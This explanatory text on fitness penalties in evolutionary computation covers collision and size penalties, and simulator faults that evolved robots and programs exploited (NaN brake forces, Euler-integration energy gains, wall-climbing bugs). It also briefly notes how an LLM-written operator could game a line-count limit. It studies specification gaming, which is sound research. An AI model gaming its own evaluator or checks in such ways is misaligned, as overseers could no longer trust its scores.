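So far the sensor has counted collisions correctly, and the difficulty has been deciding how much to penalise them. Now suppose a robot drives into a wall and slides along it for 20 metres. The sensor counts only new contacts, so it registers one collision. The robot scores 20 − λ and beats the careful driver whenever λ is below 8.

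A weight of 2.5 fixes the problem with the fast driver but leaves the slider with 17.5 points. A weight of 9 would cut the slider's score to 11, below the careful driver's, but would also give 11 to a driver that covered 20 metres and tapped a wall once. Both have one recorded contact, so they would score the same at any weight. If the slider started the run already touching the wall, the sensor might register no new contact, and the slider would score 20 at every weight.

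The fast driver wins because the evaluator records its four collisions but weights them too lightly. The slider wins because the measure *p* does not track what the designer dislikes. A designer can usually tell which problem occurred by comparing the winner's recorded violations with a video of the run. If the log contains many collisions, the weight is too low, but if the log is nearly clean and the video shows the robot scraping along a wall, the measure is wrong.

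Suppose the designer penalizes seconds of contact instead, and that an ordinary bump lasts half a second and the slide lasts 20 seconds. Any penalty above 0.4 points per second now puts the slider below the careful driver. But the fast driver's four bumps total only 2 seconds, so the careful driver beats it only if the penalty exceeds 4 points per second. The clumsy driver, with 1.5 seconds of contact, beats standing still only if the penalty is below 3.33. No weight meets both of the last two conditions, so the earlier conflict remains.

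Work on constrained optimisation supports basing penalties on the extent of a violation. Coello Coello reports that Richardson and colleagues found penalties based on distance from the permitted region do better than penalties that only count broken constraints. When valid solutions are rare, counting alone is unlikely to find any, because two candidates that break the same number of constraints get the same penalty however close either is to satisfying them. Kuri Morales solved several difficult problems with a counting penalty, but on one of them the first generation contained no valid solutions, and he had to run a separate evolutionary search to supply a starting population.

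### Parsimony pressure

The longest-running use of penalties in genetic programming is to limit program size. Evolved programs tend to bloat, growing larger without scoring any better. Soule, Foster and Dickinson (1996), in *Code Growth in Genetic Programming*, found that unconstrained programs grew indefinitely and that most of the growth was code with no effect. When they removed that code, programs grew by adding functional code that never ran, such as instructions in a branch the program never takes. Of their two remedies, only penalising length kept program size bounded.

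This penalty is called parsimony pressure. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) gives the usual form, which is the driving formula with size in place of collisions:

selection score = *f* − *c* × size

The survey reports that a constant *c* gives only partial control of average size, while covariant parsimony pressure, which resets *c* during the run, gives tight control. This method sets *c* to the covariance of size and score in the current population, divided by the variance of size. The penalised score is then uncorrelated with size, so selection in proportion to that score doesn't tend to change average program size.

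The largest safe value of *c* depends on the task. In 6-parity, a common test problem, a program must report whether an odd number of its six inputs are on. A program that ignores any input is right on exactly 32 of the 64 possible combinations, because flipping that input changes the correct answer but not the program's. If programs are trees built from two-input functions, the smallest tree that reads all six inputs has 11 nodes. A one-node tree that copies an input therefore does as well as any other tree with fewer than 11 nodes.

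An 11-node tree can solve the problem completely. It outscores the one-node tree when 64 − 11*c* > 32 − *c*, or when *c* is below 3.2. But an early 11-node tree might be right on only 33 cases, and it outscores the one-node tree only if *c* is below 0.1. With *c* = 1, the perfect tree would score 53, the one-node tree 31 and the early 11-node tree 22, so selection would discard the early improvement in favor of the one-node tree, which corresponds to the motionless robot.

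Unlike in the driving example, a safe weight exists here. Any *c* above zero favours the smaller of two equally accurate programs, so a designer can make *c* very small. It may have to be tiny, because early trees are often large. If a 127-node tree gets one extra case right, that gain outweighs the penalty for its size only when *c* is below 0.008.

### Populations of one-node programs

In *The Influence of Mutation on Population Dynamics in Multiobjective Genetic Programming* (2010), Khaled Badran and Peter Rockett describe whole populations collapsing into one-node program trees on this problem. They treated size as a separate objective with no weight. One tree ranked above another if it was at least as good on both size and errors and better on at least one. Each population held 100 trees. The top 34 passed unchanged into the next generation, and offspring filled the other 66 places.

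With crossover alone, which swaps branches between two parents, the populations collapsed in every one of many tens of runs. In one version, this took about ten generations. Crossover makes a one-node tree whenever it replaces an entire parent with a single leaf from the other. These trees rank highly because nothing is smaller, so they breed often, and two one-node parents can produce only one-node offspring.

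Badran and Rockett were following up on work by Edwin de Jong and Jordan Pollack, who had seen the same collapse and concluded that size control needed an explicit mechanism to keep the population diverse. With such a mechanism, de Jong and Pollack greatly reduced bloat and found what they believed were the smallest possible solutions to 3-, 4- and 5-parity. But they had added mutation at the same time, so their experiments could not show which of the two changes prevented the collapse.

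Badran and Rockett added only mutation. After every crossover, they replaced part of the offspring with a new random branch, and no population collapsed. Mutation can turn a one-node tree back into a larger one, which crossover between one-node trees cannot do. They conclude that mutation counterbalances the pressure towards small programs and preserves diversity.

*Evolvability degeneration in multi objective genetic programming* gives a related explanation for the surplus of simple programs, which is that they seldom produce offspring more accurate than themselves. Its method tracks how often programs of each complexity produce better offspring, and uses this to limit how many programs survive at each complexity. Across ten data sets, the method matched or outperformed seven existing methods in almost every comparison.

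Because some populations collapse, average results can make parsimony pressure look worse than it is in most runs. *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure* (1998) found that poor averages came from failed populations, which obscured the ones that had used the penalty successfully. Suppose seven runs in ten reach 60 correct cases on 6-parity and three collapse to 32. The average is 51.6, which is lower than that of an unpenalised method that reaches 55 every time, although most of the penalised runs did better. A designer who can do several runs and keep the best might reasonably prefer the penalty. The paper also proposes using the relationship between size and performance within a population as a partial sign of whether a run is succeeding.

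Parsimony pressure therefore works when the first real improvements raise fitness by more than the penalty on the nodes they need, and variation keeps producing larger programs from smaller ones. It can also improve how programs perform on new data. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) derives a limit on how much worse evolved formulas can do on unseen cases than on the data they were fitted to. One part of the limit grows with the number of formula structures the search can choose from, and favouring small formulas reduces it. The other part depends on how sensitive the predictions are to the constants in the formula, which a node count does not measure.

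Size can also be a poor measure of complexity. The formula *x* + *x* + *x* has five nodes and draws a straight line, while sin(*x* × *x*) has four and oscillates faster and faster. Sambo (2022) objects that size depends on how a program is represented and does not capture complexity consistently, and proposes using evaluation time instead. That would penalize functions more if they take longer to compute, but evaluation time also depends on the machine and on how each function is coded.

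Evolutionary systems that use language models to write code still need size control. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) uses a language model to write selection operators, the code that decides which formulas reproduce, and puts a maximum length in the prompt. Models sometimes exceed this limit, so the system also selects for both performance and short code. It measures length as the number of lines that are neither blank nor comments, so a model could lower the count without shortening the code by putting more on each line.

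## Penalties for collisions and for leaving the path in evolved robots

In the driving example, the designer subtracted points for every collision. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, evolved a real robot to drive round a corridor without touching the walls, and they subtracted nothing. Their score at each moment was a product of three factors:

V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i)

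V is the average speed of the robot's two wheels, regardless of direction. Δv is the difference between the wheel speeds, taking direction into account, so it is 0 when the robot drives straight and 1 when the wheels turn at full speed in opposite directions. *i* is the highest reading from the robot's eight infrared sensors, which respond to nearby objects. All three range from 0 to 1. A robot's fitness was its average score over a trial.

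The last factor acts as a collision penalty, but it measures closeness instead of counting impacts. It starts to lower the score when the robot is a few centimetres from a wall, so selection can favour a robot that turns away early over one that turns away late. A robot that slid along a wall would also lose points throughout the slide.

### Removing one factor at a time

A robot scores zero under this formula if it stands still (V = 0), spins in place at full speed (Δv = 1), or presses against a wall with its wheels still turning (*i* = 1). The table compares these behaviours with a robot that drives carefully at 60% of full speed, with Δv at 0.04 and *i* at 0.2. Floreano and Mondada did not run this experiment with a factor missing, so the comparison is deduced from the formula, assuming that the motionless and spinning robots are out of range of any wall.

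| Behaviour | Full score | Without speed | Without straightness | Without distance from walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spinning in place | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pressed against a wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Careful driver | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Each factor blocks one exploit, which would score highest if that factor were removed. The real corridor was 8 to 12 cm wide and the robot was 5.5 cm across, so some sensors were slightly active most of the time. That would lower the scores for standing still and spinning, but if their *i* were also 0.2, they would still score 0.8 in the columns where they win and beat the driver.

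Multiplying the factors also prevents motionless robots from outscoring clumsy drivers. In the first generations, the best robots moved forward at about 2 mm per second, when the maximum was 80. If such a robot matched the careful driver on the other two factors, it would score 0.016, while a motionless robot would score 0. Averaging the three factors instead would give the motionless robot 0.67, for being perfectly straight and clear of walls, and the slow robot 0.54. The careful driver would still score highest, at 0.73, but selection would initially favour robots that did nothing.

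### What evolved in the corridor

The Khepera was a 70-gram, two-wheeled robot that could crash into walls for weeks without breaking. A small neural network converted its sensor readings into wheel speeds, and evolution set the network's connection strengths. Each generation had 80 networks, which took turns controlling the one robot. A turn lasted 80 actions of 300 milliseconds each. Between turns, the robot drove at random speeds for five seconds so that no network started where the previous one had stopped. A generation took about 39 minutes, and the usual 100 generations took about 65 hours.

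Most robots in the early generations rotated in place. The best ones moved slowly in a straight line, and whether they hit a wall depended largely on where they started. By about the 50th generation, the best robots drove smoothly round the whole corridor without touching anything. Floreano and Mondada repeated the experiment many times with similar results. The best networks also avoided unfamiliar objects when tested in new rooms, under different lighting, and on other robots of the same model.

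After generation 50 the robots improved only in speed. The best reached 48 mm per second in the clear parts of the corridor, even when evolution continued to generation 200. Floreano and Mondada explain that the robot updated its sensors and motors only every 300 milliseconds. At its full speed of 80 mm per second, it would have travelled 24 mm between readings, about half the distance at which it could detect a wall, and would often have crashed. The speed and distance factors in the fitness formula together gave the highest fitness at a moderate speed, although no part of the formula set a speed limit.

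The formula also treats forward and backward driving alike. But six of the eight sensors were on one side, and robots that drove with the other side in front got stuck in corners and soon disappeared from the population. The survivors did better than a hand-designed controller based on Braitenberg's vehicles, which stopped when an obstacle activated its left and right sensors equally.

This composite score worked on a physical robot, where there was no simulated physics to exploit. By contrast, Lehman and colleagues report that evolved characters in one video game got past walls by using a bug in the game engine to walk up them. The robot's task was simple, though, and Floreano and Mondada designed the formula with a particular way of driving in mind.

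### Dropping the straightness factor

In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada later dropped the straightness factor, leaving V(1 − i). They noted that a robot could now score reasonably well by spinning far from the walls. They also put the robot in an open arena and gave it a simulated battery that lasted 50 actions. The robot could recharge by passing over a black patch under a lamp in one corner. It could live for at most 150 actions and received no fitness while on the patch.

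After 240 generations, which took ten days, the best robot crossed the arena in nearly straight lines at almost full speed instead of spinning. It returned to the charger when its battery was down to about a tenth of its charge, and left again immediately.

The battery made spinning a losing strategy, although the fitness function had no term for turning. Floreano and Mondada divided each robot's total by 150, however long it lived. A perfect spinner that never recharged would run out of power after 50 actions and score 50/150, or 0.33. They estimated that the highest possible score in that arena was about 0.7, so a robot that kept recharging could score well above the spinner even though it lost points near the walls.

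This result doesn't contradict the table, because the table applies only when every robot runs for the same time. It shows that a missing factor produces an exploit only if nothing else in the evaluator lowers the score for that behaviour. The method also worked less well when Floreano and Mondada put obstacles in the arena. After almost 1,000 hours of evolution, the best robots could reach the charger from only a few starting positions.

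### Three scores in three labyrinths

In *Nature versus Nurture in Evolutionary Computation*, Wales, Wells and Meeden compared three fitness functions for a simulated Khepera robot that had to travel the full length of a winding passage. They used three labyrinths. One had only right-angled turns, another added a dead end, and the third had turns of many angles and passages of uneven width. They evolved controllers four times for each pairing of fitness function and labyrinth, for a total of 36 runs. They then tested the best controller from each run four times in every labyrinth and recorded whether it completed the path, which measured success separately from the scores used for selection.

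Wales and colleagues reasoned that a robot in the middle of a passage was avoiding the walls, so the sensor-based score rewarded equal readings on the robot's left and right. Evolution found "numerous loopholes", simpler, unwanted behaviours that scored well. The researchers modified the score repeatedly and ended with a product of centredness, speed and straightness, minus a penalty for collisions. They don't describe the individual loopholes, but these could have included standing still midway between two walls or staying where nothing was in range on either side, since both give equal readings.

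Controllers trained with the patched score still rarely completed a path, and of the four trained in the right-angled labyrinth, only one ever did. One success in four runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 1% and 80%, so four runs are too few to estimate how often this score would produce a good controller.

For the behaviour-based score, Wales and colleagues dropped centredness and kept the reward for fast, straight driving and the deduction for collisions. Controllers that evolved under this score in the many-angled labyrinth did well in all three labyrinths, including the one with a dead end, which they had not encountered in training. No other combination of score and training labyrinth generalised as well. But when controllers evolved under the same score in either of the other two labyrinths, most failed. Those robots tended to turn around at a bend and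 drive back, and some went back and forth along one straight section until time ran out.

That failure looks like an exploit, although Wales and colleagues don't call it one. A robot shuttling along a straight passage moves fast, drives straight except at the ends, and hits nothing. The score didn't measure progress through the labyrinth, so shuttling could score about as well as finishing, and a heavier collision penalty would not have changed that. Wales and colleagues suggest that right-angled labyrinths let a robot manage with blind turns of 90 or 180 degrees, whereas bends of different angles forced it to keep checking its sensors as it turned.

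The coverage score was the simplest. It divided the labyrinth into a grid and counted the squares that the robot visited, with no terms for speed, straightness or collisions. Robots responded by weaving from side to side. The squares were 30 units wide and the robot was 60, so one passage could contain more than one row of squares. A robot driving straight for 300 units might enter 10 squares, while one that swung between two neighbouring rows could enter up to 20. A trial was also long enough for two laps, and a second lap over the same squares added nothing to the score, so a robot lost little by weaving unless it became too slow to finish.

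Some robots slowed down too much, clung to the walls and failed to complete the path. Others consistently finished the right-angled labyrinth, so weaving, though inelegant, was compatible with the intended goal there. In the other two labyrinths, the coverage score did not produce noticeably better results than the sensor-based score.

The collision deductions may have taught robots to keep clear of walls. Robots trained under the two scores that included a deduction never got stuck on corners or projections, and their most common failure was doubling back. Robots trained for coverage mostly failed by getting stuck. But the scores differed in other ways too, and there was no comparison of the same score with and without the deduction. The 16 tests behind each result used only four controllers, so they are much weaker evidence than 16 separate runs would be.

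### How much the designer already knows

*Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) sorts the fitness functions from two decades of research into seven classes, according to how much the designer must already know about the solution. For example, a designer who scores a robot on fast, straight driving is assuming that this will get it through a labyrinth, while one who scores it on finishing doesn't need to know how it will get there.

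| Class | What earns a high score | Designer knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Matching a set of known correct responses | Very high |
| Behavioural | Acting in specified ways, such as driving straight | High |
| Functional incremental | A simple skill first, then harder ones | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | Some degree of success, often combined with specified ways of acting | Moderate |
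| Environmental incremental | The same task in increasingly difficult surroundings | Moderate |
| Competitive | Doing better than rival robots | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | Completing the task by any means | Very low |

Nelson and colleagues class Floreano and Mondada's corridor score as behavioural. Behavioural and tailored functions were by far the most common, and designers arrived at them by trial and error. A patch can move a score up their scale. One group evolved Lego robots, scoring them on the distance they travelled after a settling period like the one Sims used, and Nelson and colleagues note that the settling period makes this score slightly tailored.

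Several projects in the survey penalised collisions explicitly. Simões and Barone started each of their six real robots with 4,096 points. A robot gained 10 points for every second of forward movement, lost 10 for a collision while driving forward, and lost 30 whenever it gave a forward command that lasted less than 15 seconds. A robot therefore lost three times as many points for ending a forward command early to avoid an obstacle as for hitting it, although a robot that hit something might have to end the command early anyway. High-scoring controllers evolved within 200 generations.

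Quinn and colleagues evolved controllers for three robots to move in formation, and multiplied the whole score by a factor that shrank towards zero as collisions accumulated. All 100 runs eventually produced a team that could move in formation, and the controllers also worked on real robots. This is further evidence that a multiplied penalty can work, and it comes from a much larger sample than most of this research offers.

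A less obvious problem with Hoffmann and Pfister's score was that a robot could score higher by crashing late than by getting partway to the goal safely. Their robot had to reach a goal without hitting anything, and a collision ended the trial. According to the survey's summary, a robot's score was the fraction of the time limit it had survived if it crashed, and the fraction of the distance to the goal it had covered if it didn't. A robot could therefore stand still for 90% of the time limit, drive into a wall and score 0.9, while one that got halfway to the goal without crashing would score only 0.5.

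After 30 generations, Hoffmann and Pfister's controllers reached the goal without a collision in about half of their trials, which was worse than in similar projects. Nelson and colleagues suggest that evolution may have needed longer. The reward for a late crash is another possible reason, but the survey simplifies the formulas it reports, so the original formula may not have rewarded late crashes.

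Other robots learned to avoid obstacles without any collision term. One group scored a Lego robot only on the distance it drove around a circuit with small obstacles along the walls. After 20 generations, the best controller avoided the obstacles and was slightly faster than one written by hand. Another group evolved an indoor blimp for speed alone, and it learned to keep off the walls, also in 20 generations. In both cases collisions already lowered the score, because a robot stuck against a wall covers no ground. In the driving example, the fast driver lost no distance when it hit things, so its designer had to add a penalty. A designer who cares about damage to the wall would have to add one too, even if collisions slowed the robot down.

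Scores with less designer knowledge can work, but the usual reason for using scores with more is that an aggregate score gives selection no basis for choosing between robots when none in the first population can complete any of the task. *The Effect of Fitness Function Design on Performance in Evolutionary Robotics* (2015) tested four of the seven classes on simulated tasks that included obstacle avoidance, and confirmed that adding designer knowledge can make a task easier.

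Building more knowledge into the score does not always produce a better robot, though. The survey describes a project that evolved box-pushing robots under four different scores. All four produced reasonably competent robots, and the best came from the simplest score, which rewarded moving the box and staying near it. Nelson and colleagues caution that the difference was not statistically significant. They also expect that most failed attempts were never published, so the success rate in their survey is a poor guide to how often a newly written score works.

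### A penalty that looked unavoidable

*A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013) gives the full history of the step counter from the nutrient-trail experiment. An organism that followed the trail earned a bonus, which made it run faster and copy itself sooner. Each new trail cell doubled the bonus, and each step off the trail cancelled one doubling. Grabowski and colleagues thought a single step past the end of the trail was unavoidable, and that step cut the bonus to half its maximum.

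The experiment used 50 populations of up to 3,600 organisms. In one population, after about 9,600 generations, an organism evolved that could follow trails with right turns without stepping off. It walked to the end, turned round and finished copying itself on the trail. Organisms received no reward or penalty for returning to cells they had already visited.

The organism counted its steps in a loop of 16 instructions. One instruction stored its own position in the program, which was 128. A counter started at 1 and rose by 1 with every step, and the loop ended when it reached 128, after 127 steps. The two right-turn trails used in evolution were 132 and 133 cells long, and each had 127 steps left after its third turn, a regularity Grabowski and colleagues had not planned. The decisive mutation inserted one instruction ahead of the loop, which moved the position-storing instruction to position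 128.

Parts of the loop had spread long before they were useful for counting. One mutation added three of its instructions and cut fitness to about 97% of the parent's. The lineage survived, and when a later mutation completed the sequence, the organism ran almost four times as fast.

The organism avoided the penalty by staying on the trail, without exploiting a faulty sensor or a gap in the scoring rule. By that standard the solution was legitimate, but it was narrow. The organism still took one step too many on left-turn trails. When Grabowski and colleagues lengthened a familiar right-turn trail, it turned back before the end. On an unfamiliar left-turn trail, it went the wrong way at the first turn. On a long, unfamiliar right-turn trail, it walked the whole way, stepped off the end and never finished copying itself.

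## Simulator faults that hide a violation or give free reward

The organism with the step counter avoided its penalty by staying on the trail. A candidate can also do what the designer penalised and still avoid the penalty, because the penalty is based on the violation the evaluator computes, which can be wrong. Suppose a brake may apply at most 360 units of force and a candidate applies 10,000. If a faulty simulator computes the force as zero, the candidate incurs no penalty. Other faults add reward that the candidate did not earn.

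In the cases below, the designers chose sensible quantities, such as force, speed or height, but the simulator calculated them incorrectly. The case of the robot that slid along a wall was different because its designer had chosen a poor measure.

### Four penalties for stopping an aircraft

In the late 1990s Robert Feldt, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, used genetic programming to evolve brake controllers for landing aircraft. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a computer resets the brake pressure on the drums every 10 metres. Feldt wanted many different programs for this task, so that a vote among several could override an error in one.

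Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, scored the programs entirely by penalties, on four criteria:

- Overrun: the aircraft must stop within 335 metres.
- Cable force: the limit is 360 kilonewtons.
- Pilot deceleration: the limit is 2.8 g, or 2.8 times the acceleration due to gravity.
- Hook force: the limit is what the aircraft's structure can bear, which depends on its mass and speed.

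The penalties add up over the four criteria and over 25 test aircraft, so a perfect program scores zero.

The overrun penalty has three parts. If the aircraft passes 335 metres, the program gets a basic penalty of 80% of the maximum, plus a guiding penalty of up to 20%. The guiding penalty depends on how fast the aircraft is still moving, so a program that almost stopped it ranks above one that never braked. If the aircraft stops in time, the program gets only a small linear penalty, which is zero at a target distance and grows the further the aircraft stops from it, in either direction.

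The sample score in the table uses a target of 275 metres and a maximum of 1,000 points, as in a later experiment described in *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions* (Feldt, 1998). The linear part has a maximum of 30 points, as it did in half of the original settings. The aircraft arrives at 80 metres per second. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) makes the guiding part proportional to speed at 335 metres but gives no scale, so the table uses an assumed scale, with the full 200 points for an aircraft that has not slowed at all.

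| What the aircraft does | Basic | Guiding | Linear | Overrun penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at 275 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops at 220 m | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Stops at 305 m | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Passes 335 m at 10 m/s | 800 | 25 | 0 | 825 |
| Passes 335 m at 40 m/s | 800 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Passes 335 m at 80 m/s | 800 | 200 | 0 | 1,000 |

On this criterion, any stop within the limit beats any overrun, because the linear part never exceeds 30 points and an overrun loses at least 800. The other three penalties work similarly. A program that never brakes loses about 1,000 points per aircraft, or 25,000 in all. One that brakes violently enough to break all three force limits loses at least 2,400 per aircraft, or 60,000 in all. Violent braking is therefore one of the worst things a program can do, as long as the simulator computes the forces correctly.

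### A perfect score from an invalid number

Lehman and colleagues report that almost perfect programs appeared nearly at once, even for heavy bombers, although Feldt had expected evolution to take many generations. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. By their account, the programs created forces so large that the calculation overflowed, meaning that a number became too big to store and "rolled over" to zero. The evaluator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot. In the example above, the overflow would cut the violent program's score from 60,000 points to at most 750, all of it for stopping short of the target.

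Feldt (2002) had given a different account 16 years earlier, in *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms*. In that account, the programs returned "not a number", or NaN, in a specific state of the simulation. A computer produces NaN when a calculation has no meaningful answer, such as zero divided by zero. The simulator did not handle NaN properly, and the programs achieved their goal "without expending any energy".

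The 2002 account is probably closer to the real mechanism. In Java, the language of Feldt's published experiment, integers roll over when they overflow (*The Java Virtual Machine Specification*). With 32-bit integers, 65,536 × 65,536 comes out as zero. But Feldt's programs could use floating-point numbers, the usual format for fractions and very large values, and these do not roll over. When they overflow, the result is infinity (Cisco, *Floating-Point Operations*). An infinite force would exceed the 360-kilonewton limit and incur the penalty.

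NaN would not trigger a penalty, because a computer treats any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN as false. Code that adds a penalty if the force is greater than 360, or if the stopping distance is greater than 335, would add nothing if those values were NaN. If the simulation runs while the speed is greater than zero, a NaN speed would end it as though the aircraft had stopped.

This is a reconstruction, since neither account gives the code, but it explains how a program could do perfectly on all four criteria at once. Zero force alone does not explain this, because an aircraft that met no force would roll past 335 metres and incur the full overrun penalty, unless the simulator used one force value to slow the aircraft and another to calculate the penalties.

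Both accounts could be partly right. University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Weird Floating-Point Numbers* lists infinity minus infinity and infinity times zero among the operations that give NaN. An enormous brake pressure could have overflowed to infinity, and a later step could have turned the infinity into NaN. The 2018 account differs from Feldt's papers in at least one other detail. It describes landings on an aircraft carrier, but his system was for a runway and took its requirements from a US Air Force specification.

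If NaN was the exploit, it may have been very easy to find. Feldt's programs were trees that could always use subtraction and division, so a tree of only seven nodes, (*x* − *x*) / (*x* − *x*), could divide zero by zero. His published controllers average 100 nodes, and the smallest has 17. Unless his division function guarded against zero, a random starting population of 1,000 may well have contained a program that returned NaN. Returning it in the right state of the simulation might have taken a few more nodes. Feldt writes that every program in the population soon used the exploit.

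Heavier penalties would not have fixed this problem. In half of the published settings, Feldt doubled the maximum deceleration penalty from 1,000 to 2,000 points to give that criterion priority, but neither penalty is added if the comparison that triggers it comes out false.

Feldt found the fault by tracing one program's simulated landing. He corrected it, reviewed the simulator for other faults and restarted the experiment. An energy check could also have found it. The most energetic aircraft his system had to handle had 88.1 million joules of kinetic energy. Stopping it in 275 metres takes an average force of about 320 kilonewtons, so a log that shows it stopping under no force must be wrong.

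### The 80 published programs

The published results come from after the restart and look very different. Feldt ran the system five times at each of 16 settings, and each run evolved 1,000 programs for 200 generations. He then tested the best program from each run on 10,000 combinations of mass and speed. The best of these 80 programs failed 392 tests, and the worst failed 3,609. On average, they failed 13% of the tests.

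Feldt (2002), in *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability*, describes programs evolved to control aircraft braking. The early programs seemed to solve the task almost immediately, but Feldt concludes that it proved too hard for the evolutionary algorithm. Many of the evolved programs failed on light, fast aircraft by braking too hard for the pilot. Feldt suggests that they did not make proper use of the aircraft's mass, which was not among their inputs.

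Feldt's 1998 paper does not mention the exploit, but it warns that the evaluation environment must be free from errors because it is "a single point of failure". Voting among programs helps when they fail on different tests. The best improvement Feldt found from combining three of his ten best programs was a drop from 559 failures to 444. But voting cannot compensate for a faulty simulator, because the fault can reward every program for the same mistake, and then they all vote the same way. Running 10,000 extra tests in the same simulator would not reveal the fault either.

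Even after a known fault is gone, the absence of penalties can be misleading. In a larger set of 400 evolved programs, none exceeded the cable limit, and Feldt suggests that the client might be able to use a weaker, cheaper cable. But his simulator left out the oscillation caused by the tape's elasticity. If a real tape stretches and recoils, the peak force could be higher than the computed one, and the cable penalty would not account for the difference. An engineer would need to measure the forces on a real cable before choosing a weaker one.

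### Energy from the arithmetic

Sims's simulator had faults that gave free reward. The fitness of his swimming creatures depended on their speed through simulated water. The simulator advanced in small time steps, and at first it used Euler's method, the simplest way to calculate each step, which treats speeds and forces as constant during it. Lehman and colleagues report that this worked well for typical motion, but errors could accumulate when parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the errors propelled them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

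A weight on a frictionless spring shows where the energy comes from. Its energy should stay constant, but every step of Euler's method multiplies it by

1 + (ωΔt)²

where Δt is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy each second. One that swings ten times a second ends each second with about 51 times the energy it started with. Drag would take some of this away from a swimming creature, but the formula shows why fast twitching pays so much better than slow paddling.

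Small parts are well suited to twitching because, in Sims's published design, muscle strength grows with a part's cross-sectional area, while mass grows with its volume. Halving a limb in every dimension therefore at least doubles the force available per unit of mass.

The published simulator replaced Euler's method with a Runge-Kutta method that estimates its own error and adjusts the time step accordingly. With the same fixed steps, a standard fourth-order Runge-Kutta method would change the faster spring's energy by less than one part in a million per second.

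Creatures that Sims evolved for jumping exploited a fault in the collision code. When they knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way, an error threw them into the air. This is impossible in real physics because the forces between two parts of one body are equal and opposite, so they cancel and cannot lift the body's centre of mass.

Lehman and colleagues say that Sims patched this fault but do not describe the repair. His published simulator shortens a time step if parts would otherwise overlap too far, and it handles fast and slow contacts by different methods. Either feature may have been part of the repair. A penalty might have worked here, because the simulator detected the contact. But it would also have penalised harmless self-contact, and other collisions could still have triggered the faulty code.

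### Soft robots and the time step

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved robots made of soft cells. Their simulator saved computing time by estimating how finely it needed to simulate each body. It treated bodies with more cells as less stable and gave them shorter time steps.

The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the simulator use long time steps. Between steps, the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them back up. These pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

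For example, a cell moving down at 1 metre per second can sink 1 millimetre into the simulated ground in a time step of 1 millisecond, and 5 millimetres in a step of 5 milliseconds. If the ground pushes back like a spring, the energy of the push grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step gives 25 times as much. Pressing a foot into a real springy surface takes at least as much energy as the surface gives back. In the simulator, the cell meets no resistance as it sinks, so the push adds energy that the cell didn't have before.

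In this system, a robot's body determined how accurately the simulator tested it. Small bodies had an advantage even though nobody had asked for them, and a size penalty like those in genetic programming would have increased that advantage.

The repair increased damping when a robot touched the ground, raised the minimum robot size, and changed the time step calculation to reduce sinking. The new calculation dealt most directly with the cause, and the damping absorbed energy from any sinking that remained. The higher minimum size excluded the bodies that had received the longest time steps, but it would also have excluded small robots that moved legitimately. Lehman and colleagues do not report how much each change contributed. The same system also evolved robots that crawled like inchworms, using opposing muscle groups, and others that galloped on long, stiffened legs.

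### Walking up walls

In the 2005 video game NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives (NERO), players train robots that evolve during the game. Players can put up walls to teach the robots to find a way round obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that carried them up and over vertical walls. A little-known bug in Torque, NERO's game engine, made this possible. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots walked round the walls.

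The developers had relied on the simulator to make walls impassable, so they needed no penalty for climbing. This is usually stronger than a penalty, because a robot cannot trade a few lost points for a shortcut. But it depends on the simulator's code, just as a penalty depends on the code that measures the violation.

Using an established simulator reduces the risk of such faults but doesn't remove it. People had played Q\*bert for decades before an evolution strategy found its second bug, and physicists had vetted an energy model that allowed carbon atoms to occupy a single point. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, which describes a reconstruction of Sims's work on ordinary PCs, also warns of deficiencies in off-the-shelf physics engines. An evolving population can find faults that earlier users missed because it tries thousands of odd inputs, while those users mostly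 tried ordinary ones.

Simulator faults can also lower scores, and these are easier to notice. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to make a simulated robot arm reach a target in mid-air. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. Watching the arm, they found that its main motor was disabled, so it could not turn directly towards distant targets. The networks had learned to move the elbow slowly away from the target and whip it back, which swung the whole robot round by inertia. The slow progress gave Moriarty and Miikkulainen a reason to look for a fault, whereas Feldt had to become suspicious of an unusually good run.

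## Evolved programs that satisfy the tests without doing the task

Most software projects already have a test suite that can be used to evaluate programs. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and checks something about the result. The number of tests a program passes can serve as its fitness, without a physics simulation that might go wrong.

GenProg, a system for repairing buggy C programs, has used genetic programming in this way since 2009. An engineer gives it the buggy program, some tests the program already passes, and at least one it fails because of the bug. GenProg then deletes statements, replaces them, or inserts others before them (*ARJA*, 2017), and stops when a variant passes every test. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by GenProg's designers, explains that the system reorders, deletes or copies existing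 code, on the assumption that the program already contains the ingredients of a repair.

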